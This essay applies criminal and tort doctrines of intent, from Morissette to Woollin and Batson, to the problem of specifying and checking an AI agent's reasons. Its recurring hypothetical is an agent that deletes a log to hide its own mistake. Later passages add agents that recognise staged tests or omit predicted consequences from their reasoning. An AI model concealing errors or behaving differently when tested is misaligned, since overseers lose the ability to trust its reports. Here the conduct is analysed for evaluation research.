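# Mens rea and legal intent as a precedent for specifying the reasons of AI agents

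## What the law means by intent, and why the same question arises for machines

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental element of a criminal offence: what the accused wanted, knew or chose to disregard, as distinct from what the accused did. Most serious crimes have such an element, and so do many civil wrongs. Nobody can look into a defendant's head, so courts have had to work out mental states from conduct, words and circumstances, and they have been doing it for centuries. Their rules for the job are a possible precedent for a newer problem, that of setting requirements on the reasons for which an AI agent acts. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through tools or in an environment. A reason, in this sense, is the consideration for which the agent in fact acted, which may differ from one that would merely justify the act.)

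A man leaves a restaurant with a black umbrella that belongs to another guest. He may have mistaken it for his own, or he may have known it was not his and wanted it. A camera would record the same actions in either case, but he is a thief only if he knew. The two cases differ in whose umbrella he believes it is, since in both he means to keep it. A guest who knowingly borrows someone else's umbrella to fetch his car, and means to bring it back, shares the thief's belief but has a different plan. He is not a thief either under English law, which requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently.

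The example updates an old one. In *People v. Devine*, a larceny case about a man who carried off and sold hogs he honestly believed were his, the court borrowed an illustration from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. A farmer who drives a neighbour's stray sheep along with his own flock, or shears one by pure mistake, commits no felony. If he knows whose sheep it is and puts his own mark on it, that is evidence of a felony. A witness can see the marking, so Hale's version also hints at how intent might be proved.

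In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case of a scrap collector named Morissette, who had gone onto an Air Force practice range, removed about three tons of used bomb casings, flattened them and sold them. By the Court's account, he worked in broad daylight without any effort at concealment and told investigators the whole story when they asked, saying he had thought the casings were abandoned. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly converting government property worth $84. In *Morissette v. United States* (1951), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction on the view that he knew what he was taking and was merely denying an "evil or felonious intent". The Supreme Court reversed that decision. As Casebriefs, a study site for law students, summarises the rule, a statute's silence about intent does not remove intent from the crime. Nobody disputed that Morissette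 took the casings, so his guilt depended on what he had believed about them.

### Four levels of culpability, and liability without any

American lawyers get much of their vocabulary for intent from the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted this model statute in 1962. It has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four levels of culpability. A driver who hits a pedestrian can illustrate all four, and U.S. Supreme Court justices used several such examples in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a dispute over whether a reckless assault counts as a "violent felony".

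A driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose, because it is his conscious object to cause the result. Suppose instead that he is driving a getaway car, sees someone in the road and keeps going. He would prefer a clear road, but he acts with knowledge because he is aware that he is practically certain to hit the person. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that such a person acts knowingly "whatever his affirmative desire".

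A driver goes through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and runs over a child, without wanting to or being practically certain that he would. He is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his place. If the thought of children in the street never occurred to him, he is at most negligent. He is negligent if he should have been aware of the risk and his failure to notice it was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. The collision might look the same on film whatever the driver's state of mind.

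A person can also be liable whatever his mental state. The Code's term for this is "absolute liability", though "strict liability" is more common. A legislature might punish a driver for exceeding the speed limit even if his speedometer was broken and he had no reason to doubt it. The Code's drafters confined absolute liability to "violations", their class of minor offences, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears". The New Hampshire General Court enacted a similar scheme in its *General Requirements of Culpability*, under which a person can be guilty of a violation without regard to any of the four levels of culpability.

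Under the Code, a prosecutor who has to show recklessness can also succeed by showing knowledge or purpose. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. The mental state requirement applies separately to each material element of the offence. The umbrella thief takes the umbrella on purpose and knows that it belongs to someone else, so the question of whether he acted intentionally is incomplete until someone specifies the element in question. The Code needs no separate theory of mistake, because a mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. An honest but grossly careless mistake therefore defeats a charge that requires knowledge, but not a charge of negligence.

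### Intent in tort, and the difference between intent and motive

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, defines intent more broadly than the Code, where "intentionally" means only purposely. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's statement of tort law, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or act "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". The getaway driver therefore intends the injury under tort law but only knows of it under the Code. Some criminal law also defines intent broadly. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a chapter of model instructions for juries in federal criminal trials, defines "intentionally" to include both desire and practical certainty. Anyone who claims that a person or a program "intended" something therefore has to say which definition they are using.

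Courts also have to say what the intent was directed at. *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana appeal reprinted in CALI's torts casebook chapter *Intent*, depended on that question. Michael Derouen, fooling about at work, pointed a cutting torch between the legs of a colleague who was welding and released gas. It ignited, and the colleague, Eusebio Villa, suffered second-degree burns. Derouen had not meant to burn anyone. Defence lawyers told the jurors that they had to find an intent to hurt or burn. The jurors sent the judge confused questions about this and found no intentional tort. The appeal court reversed. Battery requires an intent to make the contact, but the defendant need not have intended the injury that follows. Derouen and his insurer had to pay $174,307.

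Under the Third Circuit instruction, the judge tells jurors that motive is what prompts a person to act, while intent is only the state of mind with which the person acts. A man who steals an umbrella for his sick mother and a man who steals one to sell have different motives but the same intent, and both are guilty of theft. Motive alone is not enough to convict or acquit, though jurors may treat it as evidence of intent.

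The word "reason" can mean a person's immediate aim or the further reason behind it. Most criminal offences depend only on the immediate aim (he took it to keep it) and treat the further reason (he needed the money) as background. A few legal rules make the further reason decisive. For example, a lawyer may remove a juror on almost any ground except race. A requirement on an AI agent's reasons could cover either kind, and each would need different evidence.

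### Traces, policies and what a specification can reach

The umbrella problem has an exact counterpart in software. A trace is the record of one run of an agent, written as a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, in which each s is the state of the environment at a step and each a is the action the agent took there. A behaviour-only specification is a requirement that accepts or rejects traces and contains nothing about why the agent acted. "Never delete a file outside the project folder" is one, and an agent meets it if no trace it can produce includes such a deletion. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in every situation it might meet, including those that never arose. One run reveals the policy only at the states that run passed through.

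An agent asked to free up disk space might delete an old log file that was past its retention date but also recorded a mistake the agent had made the week before. One agent might delete the file because it had expired, and another to conceal the mistake. Their traces would be identical, so any specification that covers only behaviour and allows the honest deletion also allows the concealment. The specification could forbid deleting any log that records an error, but then the honest agent would be in breach. A law against taking other people's umbrellas would have the same defect if it applied even to people who believed the umbrella was their own.

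The two agents' policies do differ, however. They will choose differently if the log has expired but shows no mistake, or if it shows a mistake but has not expired. An investigator with a copy of the agent can stage those situations, which no one could do with Morissette. A requirement can also cover pairs of runs, for instance that the agent's choice must not change when only the record of its mistake changes. Such a requirement mentions only behaviour, but it comes close to being a requirement on reasons, and formal definitions of intent build on comparisons of this sort. But there are far more situations than anyone can stage, an agent might recognise a staged one, and behaviour cannot separate two considerations that always occur together.

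Many agents built on language models also write a chain of thought, the text of intermediate reasoning that comes before an action or answer. This text is evidence of the agent's reasons, roughly as a defendant's own account is evidence of his, and someone has to decide how much of it to believe.

### Inferring a mental state, deeming it, or dispensing with it

Judges and legislators cannot observe the mental states they care about, but they can deal with this in several ways. They can let the fact-finder infer the state from evidence. They can deem it, treating the person as having it whatever the person thought. Or they can make liability independent of it. The word "intent" often stays in the rule whichever they choose.

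Jurors in a criminal trial ordinarily infer intent from evidence. The Third Circuit's instruction starts from the premise that "one cannot read another person's mind". Jurors may consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, along with the surrounding circumstances. They may, but need not, find that he intended the natural and probable consequences of what he knowingly did. According to the commentary on the instruction, judges should not make this permissive inference sound like a mandatory presumption, even one the defendant could rebut. The evidence jurors may use is also limited. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the Third Circuit overturned a conviction because the trial judge had told jurors they could infer intent from statements the defendant "omitted", when he had stayed silent after his arrest.

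In *Villa v. Derouen*, the judges inferred intent from the circumstances. Derouen testified that he had not meant the gas to touch Villa, only to get his attention. The judges rejected this because Villa was welding and the noise would have drowned out the torch, so the gas could only have got his attention if he felt it. They inferred the means Derouen must have had in mind from the end he admitted and circumstances that nobody disputed. Morissette did his loading in daylight, which supports a similar inference in his favour, since people who know they are stealing tend to hide it.

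Deeming is quite different, although it looks similar on paper. If Derouen had aimed at a Mr Jones and hit Villa, he would have had no intent towards Villa. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, as CALI explains it, Villa could sue him anyway, because the intent towards Jones counts as intent towards the person he hit. Evidence about what Derouen thought of Villa would not help him, because the doctrine does not require any actual intent towards Villa. The doctrine also applies across different wrongs, so an intent merely to frighten can serve as the intent for a battery.

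One provision of the *Model Penal Code* falls between inferring a state of mind and deeming it to exist. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. The guest who thinks the umbrella is very probably someone else's therefore counts as knowing that it is someone else's. The jury must still find that he was actually aware of the high probability, but this is a weaker state of mind than "knowledge" ordinarily suggests.

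Strict liability allows conviction without proof of a mental element for all or part of a crime. ICLR's *Mens rea and actus reus*, a glossary entry from the publisher of English law reports, distinguishes crimes that need no such proof at all from those that need it for only some elements. Negligence is similar because it is an objective standard, based on what a reasonable actor would have noticed or done. Jurors can find a driver negligent without finding that he thought of any danger, although the circumstances he knew about still count.

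Dropping the mental state requirement removes the need to prove intent, but it also removes the distinction between the thief and the absent-minded guest. Deeming a person to have intended something loses part of that distinction less visibly, because a reader who sees "intended" in a judgment may think the court found a fact about the person's mind when it applied a rule. That risk is greater for AI agents, because there is less agreement about what the fact would be.

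### Whose state of mind

No AI agent can be a defendant under the Code as it stands. "Person" and "actor" cover human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, and an "act" is a bodily movement. When an agent does harm, a prosecutor has to look to the developer who built and trained it, the deployer who put it into service or the user who gave it the task. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains why there may be no obvious person to punish even when there are real victims. Developers often cannot predict what their systems will do, which makes it hard to prove that they knew, and providing a tool with many lawful uses is poor evidence of intent to help a criminal.

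The cases that Just Security collects all concern a human's state of mind. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a neighbour in an apartment building. The California Supreme Court's test for murder was whether their owner had been aware that her own conduct endangered someone's life, and the dogs' motives were not at issue.

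With AI agents it may be, because the agent's reason can differ from the intentions of the people around it. In the log file example, the user wanted disk space. The deployer may have seen earlier runs delete error logs and let the agent carry on, which starts to look like recklessness. The developer may have trained it in a way that favoured clean error records and never noticed. None of them wanted anything concealed, but the agent may still have deleted the file because of what was in it. Conversely, a user who does want evidence destroyed can tell an agent that the file has expired, and the agent will delete it for an innocent reason. Whether an agent has beliefs or desires in the full sense is disputed, but a requirement on its reasons may need less than that, perhaps only that some consideration did or did not change what the agent did.

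The legal cases and experiments in the remaining sections bear on two questions. The first is how courts establish a state of mind they cannot observe, and how far anyone can trust the result. The second is whether the same method would work for someone who wants to require an AI agent to act for some reasons and not others, and then to check that it has.

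## Inferring intention from foresight in murder cases

In English law, a killing is murder only if the defendant intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. Jurors find this intention harder to judge when the defendant caused a death while trying to do something else, such as escape or frighten someone, than when he stabbed the victim in the chest. Between 1960 and 1998, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, heard several appeals about such defendants and changed its position more than once on how foreseeing a death relates to intending it.

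### From a presumption to virtual certainty

On the evening of 2 March 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich in south-east London with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Leslie Meehan, a police constable who knew him, looked in and told him to pull over. Smith accelerated. Meehan hung on to the side of the car for about 130 yards as it zigzagged. He hit three oncoming cars and then fell under a fourth, which killed him. Smith came back to the scene. Another officer testified that Smith said "I only wanted to shake him off", but Smith denied saying this.

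The trial judge told jurors that this might well be the truth, but that they could still convict Smith of capital murder if a reasonable man would have realised that serious harm was likely. They convicted, and the judge sentenced Smith to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the offence to manslaughter, holding that the jury should have decided what Smith himself realised during the drive, which lasted about ten seconds. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, held that once jurors were sure Smith had aimed an unlawful and voluntary act at someone, it did not matter what he "in fact contemplated".

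Judges had long told juries that a man is presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of his acts. Kilmuir turned this maxim into something close to a fixed rule, which a defendant could escape only by showing insanity, diminished responsibility or an incapacity to form any intent. One of his precedents was the 1912 appeal of Philpot, who had strangled his wife. The jurors told the trial judge that they were "unanimously and emphatically" of the opinion that Philpot had not realised the consequences. Despite this finding, the judge told them that a man is held to intend the consequences of his act and asked them to reconsider, and they returned a verdict of murder.

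Lawyers disliked the decision in Smith's case, and many trial judges are said to have ignored it. Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, under which a court or jury is not bound to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. The court or jury must decide from all the evidence whether the person did intend or foresee it. The minister, Mr Taverne, told MPs that the clause would apply a subjective test to murder and other crimes (Hansard, 1967). Jurors could still reason from what usually happens to what the defendant must have expected, but judges could not require them to.

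Section 8 did not settle how much foresight was enough. Mrs Hyam feared that her former lover, Mr Jones, was about to marry a Mrs Booth. One night she made sure that Jones was not at Mrs Booth's house, went there and set it alight with petrol, taking care not to disturb anyone. Two of Mrs Booth's children died. Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict if she knew that serious injury was highly probable, and in 1974 the law lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two. Of the three in the majority, one thought that foreseeing a high probability of death or serious injury was enough, another that foreseeing a probability was enough, and the third that realising there was a serious risk was enough.

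The law lords tried again in *R v Moloney* (1985). Alistair Moloney, a 22-year-old soldier on leave, had sat up drinking with his stepfather after a family party. By his account, they argued about who was faster with a shotgun, and his stepfather sent him to fetch two. Moloney loaded first and pulled the trigger on the gun's empty barrel to show that he had won. His stepfather dared him to fire, and he did. "I didn't aim the gun," he told detectives. "I just pulled the trigger and he was dead."

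Lord Bridge thought the only question was whether Moloney realised, as he pulled the trigger, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If he did, he intended to kill, even though nobody disputed that he loved the man. If it never crossed his mind, he was guilty of manslaughter. The trial judge had instead read the jury a textbook definition that says a man intends anything he foresees will probably happen. After four hours the jurors asked for "clarification of intent", and about an hour after getting it they convicted Moloney of murder. The law lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

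Lord Bridge also suggested two questions for the rare jury that needed help with foresight: was death or serious injury a natural consequence of the act, and did the defendant foresee it as one? Appeal judges rejected these questions about a year later, in the case of two striking miners, Hancock and Shankland. The men had pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. They said they had meant to block the road and frighten the passenger, but the jury was given Lord Bridge's questions and convicted them of murder. The appeal judges found the questions misleading because they left out probability. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a consequence is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it and, if he foresaw it, that he also intended it. Jurors who follow this advice make two uncertain inferences, first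 that the defendant foresaw the consequence and then that he intended it.

In the Court of Appeal case *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, turned these speeches into a direction that trial judges could give to juries. Ransford Nedrick had poured paraffin through the letter box of a woman he had a grudge against and set it alight, killing her 12-year-old son. He told police that he did it "just to wake her up and frighten her". Under Lord Lane's direction, jurors in such a case may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

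The House of Lords approved this test in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The judge first gave Lord Lane's direction, but the next day he told jurors that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Lord Steyn held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter, and the law lords quashed the murder conviction.

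Lord Steyn admitted that the test has a drawback. Lord Bridge had imagined a terrorist who plants a bomb and gives enough warning to clear the building, knowing that a disposal team will almost certainly come. If the bomb kills one of the team, the terrorist may not be guilty of murder, because he did not foresee the death itself as virtually certain. Lord Steyn was content for such cases to be treated as manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

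### Is such foresight intention, or evidence of it?

Lord Steyn described the effect of the direction as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", but the direction itself is weaker. Under it, jurors may not find intention without foresight of virtual certainty where the defendant had no purpose to kill or injure. That makes such foresight necessary, but the wording does not make it sufficient. The law lords also replaced Lord Lane's "infer" with "find" for clarity, although the change can suggest that jurors no longer need to take any step from foresight to intention.

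Lord Bridge had left the same ambiguity in *Moloney*. He said that foresight of consequences belongs to the law of evidence, not the substantive law. But he also gave the example of a man fleeing pursuit who boards a plane in London that he knows is bound for Manchester. The man intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. *Woollin: More on Foresight and All That*, a commentary on the later case, interprets this to mean that foresight is ordinarily only evidence, but that a result the defendant foresees as inevitable is an exception and counts as intended.

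The Court of Appeal considered this question in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). A group of young men robbed someone outside a club, later forced him into a car and threw him off a bridge into a wide river, where he drowned. One of them testified that the victim had said he could not swim. The trial judge told jurors that they could find intent proved if each defendant appreciated that death was virtually certain. According to a digest by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the appeal judges held that this went too far, because the law had "not yet reached" such a definition of intent. They still upheld the convictions, reasoning that if the defendants knew the victim would drown and had no intention of saving him, no jury could have failed to find that they intended his death. The judges saw "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence, which lets jurors infer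 intent from such foresight, and a rule of law, which requires them to find it.

In some cases, it matters whether foreseeing a virtually certain result counts as intending it or is only evidence of intention. In 1947 an appeal court quashed Steane's conviction for doing acts likely to assist the enemy with intent to do so. He had broadcast for German radio during the war and said he did it to save his wife and children. If such foresight is intention, a man who knows his broadcasts will help the enemy intends to help, even if he is protecting his family. If it is only evidence, jurors can accept that he knew and still decide that he intended to save his family. Kilmuir treated the case as special because the offence required an actual desire to assist. Lord Bridge quoted the judgment as the clearest exposition of the law he knew.

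The evidential reading lets jurors find that a defendant like Steane did not intend a result he foresaw. But if a defendant had no purpose to kill and foresaw the death as certain, jurors need some further fact to decide whether he intended it, and none of these judges said what that fact is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the English test to an AI agent, because an engineer can't write a test for an undefined fact. An engineer can at least try to specify what the agent must have predicted and how confidently, and researchers have produced formal versions of oblique intention along those lines.

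The Law Commission (2026), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed that killing with intent to cause serious injury should be second-degree murder, and that attempted first-degree murder should require an intention to kill. Jurors would then have to decide which result a defendant intended, as well as whether he intended harm at all. The consultation on *Law of homicide* (2026) opened on 17 June 2026, with responses due by 30 September.

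### What American judges may tell a jury

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the natural-consequences presumption on constitutional grounds. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but argued that a personality disorder, made worse by alcohol, meant he had not done it purposely or knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts", and Sandstrom was convicted. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because a reasonable juror could have thought the instruction required the jury to find intent, or required Sandstrom to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

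In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the judge had told jurors that the presumption "may be rebutted". Raymond Franklin, a Georgia prisoner, had escaped during a visit to a dentist. He pointed a stolen pistol at a resident at his front door and demanded his car keys. The man slammed the door, the gun went off, and the bullet went through the door and killed him. Franklin said it was an accident. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was unconstitutional because a juror could still have understood that Franklin had to prove he lacked intent. The majority thought even a rebuttable presumption took too much of the decision away from the jurors, whereas Kilmuir had thought it unnecessary to tell Smith's jury that the presumption was rebuttable.

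Permissive inferences like the one in the Third Circuit's instruction remained valid after both cases, provided that reason and common sense support them on the facts proved. The difference between "may" and "must" determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle what the defendant intended. If a jury has no idea what Franklin was thinking, a mandatory presumption would require it to convict him, while a permissive inference would not. Psychologists have tested whether jurors can keep distinctions of this kind apart.

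Some legislatures have kept the presumption. The Bahamian penal code presumes that a person intended an event if reasonable caution would have shown him that his act would probably cause it, unless it is shown that he believed otherwise. In *James Miller v The King* (2023), a bank robber had fired a shotgun towards a police car and hit an officer in the head with eleven pellets. The Privy Council in London, hearing the final appeal from the Bahamas, called the code's approach cumbersome and unnecessarily complex. The judges thought it would have been enough to tell jurors that they must be sure the robber intended to kill her. To decide that, the jurors could consider that he had gone to the bank with a loaded shotgun and a bulletproof vest.

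### Three further ways to prove knowledge

Judges have also had to decide whether a defendant knew something he did not admit to knowing. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a Washington tort case, Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt, who had arthritis, was about to sit in it. She fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her and dismissed the claim. The state supreme court sent the case back for a finding on whether Brian had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge then found that she had already begun to lower herself slowly when Brian moved the chair, and that he knew what she was doing. The judge had to determine what Brian himself knew, but inferred it from what anyone there would have seen. Garratt won $11,000.

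Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company bought a French firm's deep fryer, copied everything except the cosmetic features and sold the copies for resale in the United States. It asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the product. The U.S. Supreme Court held that inducing someone to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the infringement, and that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The *Model Penal Code* requires only awareness of a high probability. The Court's added condition excludes people who are merely careless about finding out.

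In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the government used evidence about other drug couriers to argue that the defendant knew what she was carrying. Border officers had found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in a car that Delilah Diaz was driving into California, and she said she didn't know it was there. A federal agent testified as an expert that most such drivers know they are carrying drugs, because traffickers do not usually trust large loads to people who don't. A federal rule of evidence forbids an expert to say whether a defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the agent had not broken this rule, because he gave an opinion about most couriers and not about Diaz herself. Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent that the testimony let the government give the jury an expert's view of her state of mind indirectly.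 His objection has force, because jurors could use the generalisation only by applying it to her.

### What the circumstantial evidence assumes

In all these cases, jurors or judges inferred the defendant's state of mind from what they could observe, and each inference relied on a belief about how people think and act. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the belief behind each.

| Evidence | Example | What it assumes about people |
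|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Smith sped through traffic with a man clinging to his car | They foresee what an ordinary person would foresee |
| Planning | A robber took a loaded shotgun and wore a bulletproof vest | They prepare for what they expect to happen |
| Selective care | Mrs Hyam checked that her former lover was elsewhere | They protect those they care about and know whom they have left in danger |
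| Weapon and aim | Moloney fired a shotgun from six feet | They know what a weapon does and notice where it points |
| Concealment | Smith threw the stolen clips out of his car | They hide what they think is wrong or might be punished |
| Flight | The Bahamian robber ran from the police | They run because they know what they have done |
| Failure to help | The men on the bridge left a non-swimmer in the river | They try to undo harm that they did not want |
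| Statements | Moloney told the police operator, "I've just murdered my father" | They know their own minds and speak less guardedly just after the event |

Every row has exceptions. Miller told the jury that he ran because of earlier dealings with the police. Moloney used the word "murdered", but the law lords found him guilty only of manslaughter. Mrs Hyam took care not to wake the household, but an arsonist who simply wanted to get away unseen would have been just as quiet. Lord Hailsham, looking back on her case, nevertheless thought this care made it doubly clear that she meant to expose the people asleep there to danger. Her check on Jones is better evidence, since she would have had little reason to make it unless she expected the fire to endanger whoever was inside.

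The difference between these two facts about Mrs Hyam can be put as a ratio. If I stands for the intention and E for a piece of evidence, then

odds of I after E = odds of I before E × P(E given I) / P(E given not-I).

Evidence supports a finding of intention to the extent that people who have the intention produce such evidence more often than people who don't. Courts don't calculate this difference; jurors estimate it from a lifetime of dealing with other people. Jurors have no comparable experience of AI agents, so each row of the table needs checking before anyone applies it to them.

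The inference from natural consequences is the least safe. The Court of Criminal Appeal in Smith's case justified it by saying that a man is usually able to foresee the natural consequences of his acts. That is a claim about people, and an AI agent may not foresee the same things. It could miss a consequence that any adult would see, or see one that would occur only to a specialist. It might also describe a danger correctly when asked but take no account of it while carrying out a task. Moloney knew what shotguns do, and his case depended on whether he had that knowledge in mind when he fired. An investigator would likewise have to ask whether the agent took account of the danger when it acted, and evidence that it can answer questions about the danger would not be enough to show that it did.

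Evidence of planning and selective care carries over better to AI agents, because it depends more on how means fit ends than on human feeling. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes an expired log recording its own mistake, the agent needs only the file's date to apply the retention rule. If it first searches the logs for its own errors and then deletes only the expired ones that contain any, the search makes sense as part of hiding its mistakes but is pointless for applying the rule. Effort is weaker evidence than it would be in a person, though. A robber doesn't put on a bulletproof vest for no reason, but an agent may read dozens of irrelevant files because reading them takes almost no effort. The agent's choice of "weapon" is also weaker evidence of intent if whoever deployed it supplied the delete command and no alternative.

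As evidence of intention, concealment, flight and failure to help depend on a person's shame, fear of punishment or concern for a victim. An AI agent might hide an action because its training penalised visible errors, without representing the action as wrong. Morissette collected bomb casings in daylight, and this openness counted in his favour, but it would be weak evidence for an agent that has no fear of being caught. Flight has no close counterpart for a program that stops when its task ends. A chain of thought that mentions the consequence before the action is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives when questioned afterwards, but the agent may have predicted a consequence it did not mention.

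The kind of evidence used against Diaz could be stronger against an AI agent. Drug couriers differ in what they know, and the expert generalised from cases that investigators happened to uncover. Copies of one model start out identical, so a tester can run a thousand of them in the same situation, vary whether the log records a mistake, and count the deletions. The result would still describe only a tendency. If 90 per cent of the copies delete the log only when it contains a mistake, the copy under investigation may belong to the other 10 per cent, just as Diaz may have been one of the drivers who didn't know.

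Wilful blindness is harder to transfer to AI agents. Suppose the agent deletes the log without opening it. Under the *Global-Tech* test, an investigator would have to show that the agent represented a high probability that the log mattered, and that it left the file closed to avoid finding out. The second condition is a claim about the agent's reason, which is the kind of finding the test was supposed to help establish. The test applies to the developer as it does to any other company. A firm that strongly suspects its agent destroys evidence, and cancels the evaluation that would have confirmed it, is much like the fryer company that kept its lawyer uninformed. A firm that never thought to run the evaluation is at most negligent. Neither finding about the firm would establish why the agent deleted the file.

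## Jury selection, where the reason alone makes an act unlawful

In a murder trial, jurors decide what the defendant intended and can usually leave aside why he wanted it. American judges have to consider the why when a lawyer removes someone from a jury. Once the judge has excused people who cannot be impartial, each side may use a set number of peremptory strikes to reject others without giving a reason. A prosecutor may strike a man on a hunch or because he came back late from lunch, but striking him because he is Black violates the Constitution. The act is the same in each case and only the reason makes it unlawful, so the rulings on these strikes closely parallel a requirement on an AI agent's reasons.

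In 1880 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not limit jury service to white men. Prosecutors could still obtain all-white juries, because they often had more strikes than there were Black people in the pool. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), a prosecutor had struck all six qualified Black prospective jurors in a county where, according to the defendant's evidence, no Black juror had served in more than a decade. The Court ruled against the defendant, holding that he could not challenge the strikes based on his own trial alone and would have to show that the state removed Black jurors in case after case.

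### The three steps of *Batson*

The Court abandoned that approach in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). James Batson, a Black man on trial for burglary and receiving stolen goods, had objected when the prosecutor struck all four Black people in the jury pool. The trial judge replied that lawyers could "strike anybody they want to". Seven justices disagreed and set out a procedure that trial judges still follow.

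At the first step, the defendant points to facts suggesting that the strikes were based on race, such as a run of strikes against Black jurors. He can rely entirely on what happened at his own trial. At the second step, the prosecutor gives a neutral explanation for each strike. Affirming his good faith is not enough, and he may not say that he expected Black jurors to side with a Black defendant. At the third step, the defence can argue that the explanation is a pretext, and the judge decides whether the stated reason was the real one.

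The third step matters most, because the second is easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a man for his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Supreme Court held that an explanation at the second step need not be persuasive or even plausible, as long as it is not itself racial. The judge can still disbelieve it at the third step, and the Court has said the lawyer's demeanour will often be the best evidence. Appeal judges have only a transcript, so they overturn the trial judge's finding only if it is clearly wrong.

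### The six trials of Curtis Flowers

In 1996, someone murdered four people in a furniture shop in Winona, Mississippi. The state charged Curtis Flowers, who is Black, and Doug Evans, a white prosecutor, tried him six times. *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) concerned jury selection at the sixth trial, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion began with the history of all six.

| Trial | Strikes against Black prospective jurors | Jury | Result |
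|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 5 | All white | Conviction, reversed for misconduct |
| Second | All 5, but the judge disallowed one | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, reversed for misconduct |
| Third | 15, every strike Evans used | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, reversed under *Batson* |
| Fourth | 11, every strike Evans used | 7 white, 5 Black | No verdict |
| Fifth | No record | 9 white, 3 Black | No verdict |
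| Sixth | 5 of 6 | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, appealed to the Supreme Court |

By the Court's count, Evans had struck or tried to strike 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. The count leaves out the fifth trial, because there is no record of the race of the prospective jurors. Under *Batson*, defendants no longer had to prove a history of racial strikes, but they could still use one as evidence. The majority thought this history bore directly on what Evans intended at the sixth trial.

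The pool for that trial had 26 people, six of them Black, and Evans used five of his six strikes on Black jurors. If he had picked six people at random, the chance of striking at least five of the six Black people would have been about 1 in 1,900, so luck is a very poor explanation. But a race-neutral reason might have applied more often to Black jurors. For instance, they might have been more likely to know Flowers's family.

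The majority tested this possibility by looking at how the prosecution treated white jurors to whom the same reasons applied. The prosecution asked the five Black jurors it struck a total of 145 questions, an average of 29 each. It asked a total of 12 questions of the 11 white jurors who served. It asked Dianne Copper, who is Black, 18 follow-up questions about her relationships with Flowers's family and with witnesses. Pamela Chesteen, who is white, also knew several members of the family, but the prosecution asked her no individual questions about them. When Tashia Cunningham, who is Black, said that she worked with Flowers's sister but not closely, the prosecution called a witness to contradict her.

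Kavanaugh explained that a prosecutor who questions Black jurors at length can find something to object to in each of them, and that if the prosecutor asks white jurors few questions, the record will contain little to compare those answers with. Unequal questioning can therefore produce the neutral reasons that the prosecutor later gives. The majority accepted that it doesn't prove discrimination by itself, since a lawyer may have an ordinary reason to ask one person more than another.

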